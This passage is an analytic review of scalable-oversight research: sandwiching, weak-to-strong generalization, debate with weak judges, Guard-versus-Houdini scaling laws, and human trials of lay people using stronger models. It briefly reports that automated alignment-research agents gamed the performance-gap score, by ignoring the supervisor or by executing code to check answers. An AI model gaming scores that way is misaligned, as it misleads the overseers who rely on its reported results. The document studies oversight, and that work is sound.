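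A commenter suggested creating the conflict in chess. A weak program would learn from a strong one that sometimes recommended bad moves, and researchers could control how often. Bowman was not sure that learning from a noisy source was a problem specific to alignment. That doubt seems fair for random mistakes, but it applies less to the version that most interested the commenter, in which the bad advice came from a program trained to lose in ways a weak player would not notice.

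Another commenter objected that the setup no longer included the human's goal. This commenter found sandwiching interesting because it is hard to get information about what a person wants out of the person and into the model. A small model that judges a debate may answer more questions correctly, but the large models do not learn the small one's goal. The commenter thought artificial sandwiching could still be worthwhile if researchers gave the small model a clear goal in hidden instructions, let it interact with a large model, and checked whether the large model ended up acting on that goal.

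### Weak-to-strong generalization

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed the conversation as well as the people. A small model supervised a large one only by labeling examples for it. Burns and colleagues noted that this resembles sandwiching. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
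3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do under good supervision.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose a small model correctly classifies 60% of customer reviews as favorable or unfavorable, and a large model trained on correct labels classifies 90% correctly. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. If it copied the small model perfectly, it would score 60%, and the PGR would be 0.

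A student can outperform its supervisor because it may already have the ability to do the task from its original training. The labels then only need to indicate which ability to use.

The third step shows what the model can do under good supervision, a stage of Cotra's design that Bowman and colleagues left out of their 2022 test. The weak party also trains the strong one, as Cotra wanted. But the supervisor gets no explanations or assistants, so the experiment covers only the last of Cotra's four kinds of help, which is finding ways to get a good training signal from weak or noisy feedback.

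Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about 0.5 for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding confidence: nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a larger one |
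| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1 | Training on the conversations first, without the preferences: a gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence method rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. It worked best when the two models differed most in size. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

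Results were worst on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to real practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every example once, apparently because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language questions by about 0.15, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis that fits this result. It finds that the main limits come from the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long.

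Burns and colleagues pointed out two differences from human supervision that may make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human labels could easily learn to give the answer its supervisor would give, but a small model's mistakes may be harder to copy. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Second, the students had probably seen similar tasks done well in their original training text, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may include things no person has written down. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether the results were similar with human supervisors, for instance by having third graders supervise the strongest models.

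### PGR as a target for AI researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR by proposing training methods, testing them and sharing what they found. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with about 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97, which means the student did almost as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

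Those results were for chat tasks. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It cautioned that this early trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

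A server gave the agents a PGR score for each idea they submitted. The scores let them make progress quickly but also gave them repeated feedback based on the correct answers, the problem Yudkowsky had raised in 2021. This feedback probably helps explain why, as Anthropic observed, the agents tended to find methods that exploited features of particular models and datasets.

Some of the agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, an agent ran the programs to find out whether they worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but the mathematics example shows a limit of the PGR, which counts correct answers whether or not the supervisor contributed to them. If the supervisor represented a person with particular wishes, a student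 that ignored it would be a failure even with a high score. The commenter had made much the same objection to artificial sandwiching.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full write-up by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems right for problems with a score that a computer can calculate, and Anthropic chose this problem partly because it has one. By August 2026, a further study of automated alignment researchers was using a different score, which involves no weak supervisor and measures how much of the gap between a model's starting performance and perfect performance on safety tests was closed.

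### Weak models as judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge debates and consultancies, as Bowman had suggested. They described this as simplified sandwiching, with models in place of the non-experts and answer keys in place of the experts. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges ranged from a small model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and ran the models about five million times, which would not have been feasible with human judges.

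In three of the tasks, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see, much as in the debates about stories. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. This is closer to the situation that sandwiching is meant to imitate.

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every kind of task. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than when answering alone, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate's advantage over answering alone mostly disappeared.

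| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. One modest success among several comparisons is weak evidence that debate helps.

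Kenton and colleagues also examined what happened when the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right 88% of the time with a hidden article, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on questions with images. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the corresponding debates, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This result is more believable because Recchia and colleagues' human participants had also caught more of the model's mistakes after reading arguments for both sides. Kenton and colleagues got their result by sorting transcripts they already had.

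Other results may be specific to models. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, often even though the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. A careful person might have followed the honest debater's correction. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate. Judges from the Gemini family also rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models prefer text from their own family.

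Kenton and colleagues did not train their debaters on the judges' decisions, and the debaters, like those of Khan and colleagues, had already been trained to be honest. Kenton and colleagues also considered their debaters far from superhuman at many things, and were unsure whether people could follow a superhuman model's arguments.

### Wider gaps between overseer and model

With models on both sides, researchers can also widen the gap in ability and see how quickly oversight fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time.

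"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a contest between a "Guard," which tries to catch misbehavior, and a "Houdini," which tries to get away with it. Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each role. A model's rating in a role stays flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rises with its general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

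The four games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them; a debate in which one side argues for a false claim; a search for malicious features hidden in computer code; and a war simulation in which the Houdini tries to escalate the conflict dangerously. In Mafia, ability rose roughly in line with general ratings, and faster for the Guards than for the Houdini. This is encouraging if both sides improve together, but the Guards may still be far behind at any given gap in general ratings.

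Engels and colleagues then calculated how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which would then check the next. Adding stages narrows the gap between each model and the one it checks, but it also adds chances to fail. For example, if a single large stage succeeds 50% of the time and each of two smaller stages succeeds 80% of the time, using two stages raises the overall success rate to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Three stages that each succeed 85% of the time would lower it to about 61%.

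For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the calculated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| War simulation | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. They are bad news for anyone hoping that a chain of models will keep itself in check, but they depend heavily on the rules of the games. The Mafia games always had five villagers and one enemy, and Engels and colleagues warned that other arrangements might change the results considerably. The figures also come from curves fitted to the models' results, so they are better treated as estimates for these games than as the chance that oversight would work elsewhere. It is also hard to give a person a general rating, because someone might be excellent at noticing a suspicious remark in Mafia and unable to read the code.

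### A simulated client with a goal

In February 2026, Zhou, Xi and colleagues reintroduced the human's goal in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, though usually without a human participant. They based their work on the "sandwich" protocol and applied it to people who ask an AI system to build a website but cannot describe everything they want or check the code. They tested the first stage of such a project, in which a model writes a requirements document describing what the site should do.

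One study gathered information about real websites and had language models write a requirements document for each, representing what a client wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the client. It had the whole document but opened with a short request, such as wanting a recipe-sharing site. The study's new method divided the project into a tree of topics and asked the client to choose or rank options, though the client could also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The method revised the remaining topics as the answers came in. Finally, a model judge calculated the share of the client's requirements that the resulting document met.

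They ran 37 test cases with each of three models writing the documents.

| Model | No interaction | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasized the rise from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relative gain of 54%. But Gemini scored 0.464 when its coding tool wrote the document from the opening request alone. Structured questions raised the score by 19% over that baseline, and by about 4% in the same comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the three models scored lower with ordinary conversation than with no supervision. In the Gemini version of the new method, OpenAI's o4-mini revised the tree because Gemini did not keep to the required format. Zhou and colleagues thought this made little difference, based on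 a separate test with GPT-5.

The method seems useful, and GPT-5 produced its best result. The paper's term for the documents, "expert-level", is too strong, since even the best average left a third of the requirements unmet.

This is close to the experiment the commenter suggested to Bowman, in which a large model must find out a small model's hidden goal. The drawback is that the simulated client can consult a complete requirements document, and the judge grades the result against the same requirements. Real clients often have no complete set of requirements in mind. They may not know what they want until they see the options, or they may change their minds when they learn what something involves.

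Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated client with people on 272 questions. Human annotators read a requirements document and an unfinished conversation, then supplied the next answer. The annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's answers matched theirs 67.7% of the time. The description suggests that the second figure covers only questions on which the annotators had agreed. If so, the model's answer differed from theirs on almost a third of the clear cases. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable as simulated clients because they did not answer "don't know" or "don't care" as a non-expert would.

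The check on the model judge was also limited. Human annotators found only 0.5% of the grading criteria unreasonable, which supports the criteria. Three models agreed with one another between 87% and 90% of the time on 80 evaluations, but they could still have misjudged a document in the same way.

The tests with real people were much smaller. One hired non-expert used the method with GPT-5 on 10 cases, and the documents met more of the requirements as the questions continued. But this person worked from requirements the researchers supplied, and the test did not compare the method with ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues reported that human judges, who scored some of the finished websites, also preferred the ones built with the new method.

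Zhou and colleagues also used the simulated client's reactions to train the model that asked the questions, penalizing the model whenever the client replied "don't care." This is closer to Cotra's original aim of having non-experts train a model, but it raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised the score to 0.559, but this broke the rule that keeps expert judgment out of training.

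### How closely stand-ins match people

| Stand-in | What it preserves | What it cannot show about human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People as debaters | A human judge | How people respond to a model that argues better than any person |
| A small model that labels data | A weak supervisor training a stronger model, with a measured ceiling | Which mistakes people would make, and how easily a model would copy them |
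| A weak model as judge | A less capable judge hearing a stronger model's arguments | Which arguments people would follow, and which would mislead them |
| A weak model as guard | A gap in ability that researchers can widen | How well people would do at the same gap |
| A simulated client | A goal that the other model has to discover | How people decide when they are unsure what they want |

The surest way to check whether a stand-in is good enough is to run the same experiment with people. Similar comparisons for debate have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues note that human and model judges are both less accurate in consultancies than in debates when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. But Carro and colleagues found that human judges often corrected false beliefs after a debate, while weaker AI models did not. A team that tested those debates only on weak models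 might have abandoned a method that helped people.

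## Trials and reviews of lay people using stronger models

Researchers in medicine, biology and human-computer interaction have run experiments that, like sandwiching, involve a lay person, a model that outperforms that person, and experts who supply the right answers. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether people make better decisions when they can consult a capable model, and were not studying oversight.

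### Medical advice for the public

The closest match to Cotra's health-advice example is a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

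Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the combined list.

Three groups each consulted one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

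When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. No group of people using the models named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases or chose the right level of care in more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the model users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If the model users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

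### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which splits the loss into two parts.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first part of the drop came during the conversations, where the models mentioned a relevant condition 69% of the time on average, 26 points below their score with the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

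Two other participants described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model. Doctors treat a sudden, severe headache as a possible sign of bleeding around the brain, but a lay person had no obvious reason to know that.

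The larger part of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Someone who copied every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice what participants achieved.

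The scoring explains some of this. A list needed only one match, which favors longer lists, and a participant who had settled on an explanation might have seen no reason to write down the others. The scoring does not explain why the conditions participants did write down were so rarely correct.

A few participants did supervise the model. One, given a kidney stone scenario, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading of the symptoms and reached the right answer. Another seems to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Others judged the model's answers by their tone, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

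### Simulated patients and newer models

Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the real participants on both. Their results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario did not predict people's success in it, although ten scenarios per model are too few for a precise estimate. The simulated patients made the chatbot look more useful than it was with people, the opposite of what happened in Carro and colleagues' study, where weak models made debate look less useful.

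Exam questions were not a much better guide to how well users did. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA (*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*) that the company's current models were significantly better at health questions. In Business Standard (*AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*), one of the trial's researchers replied to this kind of objection by pointing to triage studies in which newer systems seemed to have the same problems. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failure in such tests to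 how researchers pose the questions. That study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with a newer model.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a much larger trial, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its summary on the clinical trials website Veeva, participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors. The results do not appear to be public yet.

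### Advice without a conversation

If the conversation was the whole problem, people should do better when they only have to read the advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested this with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read a real patient's description of their symptoms and decided whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. Participants then saw advice the researchers had already obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again.

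Ada's advice raised participants' accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada was right on 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so participants closed about two thirds of the gap between their initial accuracy and the app's. ChatGPT's advice made no real difference to accuracy, which went from 54.8% to 54.2%.

ChatGPT may have had little to add, since in the group's earlier research the language models that beat lay people at this kind of decision did so only slightly. Presentation may also have played a part, since some of the 24 people Kopka and colleagues interviewed separately found the amount of information from these systems overwhelming. The result for Ada is more useful here because it shows that lay people can take in good advice from a machine, at least when they don't have to describe the symptoms themselves.

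### A review of 106 experiments

Single trials can mislead, and these two covered only medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

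| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The loss from combining them was largest when the AI was stronger, as sandwiching requires. The +0.64 may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing AI helping people were more likely to be published.

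Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a single group of researchers. An AI system was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. This explanation is a plausible guess. If correct, it would be a problem for non-expert supervisors, who have to make that decision in the subjects they know least about.

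The average also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, working with AI led to a loss (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was a gain (+0.19). That gain was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit human-AI combinations because people can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Most tests of sandwiching have used questions with fixed answers, which is the less favorable kind of task for combinations.

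Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. This looks discouraging, because explaining the model's work was one of the four kinds of help Cotra had hoped for. A later reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better results in studies that told participants the right answer afterward and worse results in studies that didn't. People may need that feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But this comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

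The review's overall finding may also be out of date. Recchia and colleagues point out that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. That estimate is less precise because it is based on fewer studies, so it doesn't show that the loss had gone away. The review's search ended seven months after ChatGPT came out, and few of the experiments can have used anything like a modern chatbot.

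### Novices with more recent models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others had a choice of models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

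Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. The novices could compare answers from several models to look for errors, and they had far more time than Bean and colleagues' participants. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without the models, and another 47 did the coding tasks. Because the study was small, the fourfold gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.9.

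Results were weaker for hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in a real laboratory, found that access to language models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. However, so few people in either group finished it that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The models did help with one step, growing cells, and the researchers suspected that participants had not used the models to their full potential.

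People with some training seem to get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Unlike lay people, medical students know which details of a case matter and can probably recognize a sensible diagnosis.

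A small experiment from law supports the first of those explanations. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 Chinese undergraduates read the facts of a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, while the other students included 68.1% in descriptions that were nearly as long. The people who most need a lawyer's help may therefore be the worst at telling a lawyer or a model the relevant facts.

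### Reaching the user is not the same as oversight

These trials can show whether people benefit from the ability of the model they use. This matters because Cotra's second condition was that models be able to help non-experts, and a person who never receives the right answer cannot judge it. The trials provide much less evidence about whether any method of oversight works, because most of them did not test one. Bean and colleagues did not give participants a second model to argue the other side or a procedure for checking the chatbot's answers. When someone forgot to mention that a headache was sudden, the chatbot gave poor advice because of a failure of communication, which skill at spotting false claims would not have fixed.

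The models were not trying to mislead anyone either, so the trials are no guide to supervising a dishonest one.

Recchia and colleagues' participants grew too confident in wrong answers, while Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to use a right answer that was on the screen. Telling people to be more skeptical might reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

### Why the 2022 participants did better

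In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 test, people with the assistant beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks, but in the medical trial, people with a model scored below the model alone. Part of the reason is that the 2022 participants had no symptoms to describe and chose from four answers, while the medical participants had to name conditions themselves.

The 2022 participants also had more practice, with 100 assisted questions and feedback on each, compared with at most two scenarios in the medical trial. Feedback could well explain the difference, given the reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' studies, but the 2022 participants hardly improved as they went along, so any benefit must have come early.

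Prior knowledge probably matters more and could account for most of the 2022 gain on the exam questions, but it helps only when the model is wrong. When given the full scenario, the medical models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so even a person who corrected every mistake would have added only about five percentage points.

The result for level of care is harder to explain. Participants did no better than the models, even though the models were wrong 44% of the time and participants only had to pick one of five options. Perhaps they had little relevant knowledge to contribute, or could not tell when their own judgment was better, as Vaccaro and colleagues would predict.

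The biology study helps to separate these explanations. Its novices had each question in writing and could presumably copy it into a chat, so they did not need to describe a problem from memory. They had hours to work and several models to consult, but they lacked knowledge of biology. Even under those conditions, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

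## What was left out of the design, why, and what that shows about planning ahead

Seven months after proposing sandwiching, Cotra helped offer funding for it. On October 28, 2021, Asya Bergal posted *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, a request for research proposals in four areas of AI alignment. Cotra described one of these areas in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, writing that Open Philanthropy was especially interested in projects where non-expert raters evaluate work that requires expertise, such as legal advice, medical advice, programming or physics. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

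Some of the questions Cotra listed came directly from the original post, such as how people could train a model to translate a language they do not understand. Others were new, such as whether a model would learn to lie if it were trained partly on how much money it made in a negotiation game and partly on feedback from human raters who could not always tell when it lied. One of the suggested methods was also new. Researchers would train a model on raters' judgments of answers after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then check whether the model matched what people concluded after five hours. The five-hour judgments could then replace an expert reference.

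Open Philanthropy awarded the grants in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the total at $14.5 million. A version updated in May 2025 by Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, put it at $16.6 million. Both totals cover all the research areas. Each version lists seven recipients under human feedback, but the later one adds Daniel Kang and omits Gabriel Recchia.

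Two of the eight recipients later published experiments based on sandwiching. Samuel Bowman led the first test, and Recchia led the reanalysis of it. The funding lists include no project descriptions or individual amounts, so they do not show how much money went to work with non-expert raters or whether it paid for those two studies.

In 2022, *AI alignment prize suggestion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that the Future Fund, a new grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offer a prize for demonstrations of a "true" sandwiching project. The post warned that many ways of tackling such a project are "slightly cheating," and that the hardest version would use no information from the experts in training. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund does not appear to have offered the prize.

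Bowman and colleagues published their test the same month. The reviewer who found little sandwiching research after twenty months wrote around then and named only one big follow-up, Bowman's work using weaker models in place of people.

### No study has used the whole design

No published study appears to include all five of the parts of Cotra's design that are easy to check. In that design, non-experts train the model, neither they nor the model receives information from experts, experts judge the result, the task is open-ended, and researchers compare the result with a model that experts trained.

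The closest match to the proposal came out six months later and did not use the term "sandwiching". In September 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Ziegler, published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. People who had not read the books trained GPT-3 to summarize them by judging summaries of short sections, then summaries of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People who had read the books then rated the results, and few of the model's summaries matched the quality of human ones. Bowman and colleagues counted this among the few existing experiments on scalable oversight.

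| Study | Non-experts train the model | No expert information | Experts judge the result | Open-ended task | Comparison with an expert-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, without reading the book | Apparently | Readers of the whole book | Yes | No |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | No, they only talked to it | No, they saw each correct answer | Answer key | No | No |
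| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | A small model did | No, the small model first learned from correct answers | Answer key | No | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | No | Mostly, after the judges' initial training | Answer key | No | No |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | No | No, reference labels set the confidence cutoff | High-quality human raters | No | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Partly, through records of their work | No, the answer key picked out the best participants | Answer key | No | No |
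| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | A simulated client did | In one version | Mostly a model | Yes | Partly |

The book experiment lacked only the last part of the design, a comparison model trained by people who had read everything. But the only difference between its raters and the experts was that the raters hadn't read the book. Ziegler had pointed out a month earlier that restricting raters in this way weakens the analogy with future models. Nobody has run the same kind of experiment with raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer, no matter how much time they have.

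Zhou and colleagues came closest to Cotra's final comparison on an open-ended task. They trained two versions of their model on the simulated client's reactions, one with a reward based on the hidden requirements and one without. The version without that reward improved about 28% as much as the version with it, or about 30% as much when GPT-5 took over the other roles in the system.

Even that modest result did not carry over well to the three of five parts of each requirements document that the training left out. On those parts, the average score of the version trained on the client's reactions alone fell from 0.500 before training to 0.487, although with GPT-5 it rose slightly, from 0.606 to 0.614. Zhou and colleagues reported that both versions improved on the untrained parts. The version with the extra reward did, but the other improved only with GPT-5.

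Specialists judging outside their own subject could also provide training. Yin and colleagues used judgments that each rule out one answer to guide the design of AI systems as well as to score them. But those judgments are still expert information, because each comes from someone who knows the field of the answer it rules out.

Bowman and colleagues meant their omissions to be temporary. They expected research to go fastest if it began without participants training the model and without live experts, and thought researchers should restore both once it became clearer which methods showed promise. Four years later, most studies with human participants still leave both out.

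### Why the first test took twenty months

The wait was largely due to weak models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* suggested that applicants who needed a language model use GPT-2 or GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and offered to pay for fine-tuning OpenAI's larger models. Gopher was the first model known to beat careful non-experts on the MMLU exam questions, but DeepMind announced it only a month before the proposal deadline and did not release it.

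Bowman, a university professor, got around this by spending a sabbatical at Anthropic, which had a capable assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which described how Anthropic trained such assistants, came out thirteen months after Cotra's post. The test came out seven months later.

Those seven months are about how long human trials seem to take. Bowman had estimated that even a simple trial takes several weeks to arrange, and that researchers often have to revise the procedure many times before people can use it. So the twenty months can be roughly divided into time spent waiting for the model and for the trial.

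Wu and colleagues ran the book experiment with GPT-3 in 2021, which complicates this account. GPT-3 was strong enough to be worth supervising if the supervisors had not read the book. But it was probably too weak for most experiments in which the supervisors lacked expertise, as both Cotra and Ziegler had suspected.

### Why nobody has run the full experiment since

The same two explanations account much less well for the four years after the first test. GPT-4 scored between non-experts and experts on graduate science questions in 2023. Human trials are still slow, but Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people for one, and Carro and colleagues recruited 507 for another. Cotra's design costs more than those trials because it needs experts to train one model, non-experts to train a second, and experts again to compare them. That might discourage a university group, but it is a small expense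 for a company that trains frontier models.

Another explanation is that researchers had no method worth testing. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote that nobody had proven debate or the other sophisticated proposals in practice, which is partly why they started with plain conversation. Work on debate had begun years earlier. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 wanting to start with training on human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. An early prototype did not look promising enough to expand. A larger team started in 2018 and finished its first project with language models in 2019, after building much of the software it needed. Debates between AI models did not clearly help human judges until Khan and colleagues' study in 2024.

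Since then researchers have had a method they could use, but no one seems to have trained a language model on human judges' verdicts in such debates. The 2024 self-play study trained its debaters on a model's verdicts. Human judges in published tests have yet to do better than simply accepting a modern frontier model's answers, which is some reason to think debate is still not good enough. But Cotra proposed sandwiching partly as a way to find methods that work, so researchers don't need a proven method before running it.

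Shrinking room for improvement fits the later dates better. By January 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT had narrowed the gap Cotra saw in GPT-3, and Anthropic's assistant followed in April. By the time suitable models existed, their developers had already done much of the work intended for the non-experts.

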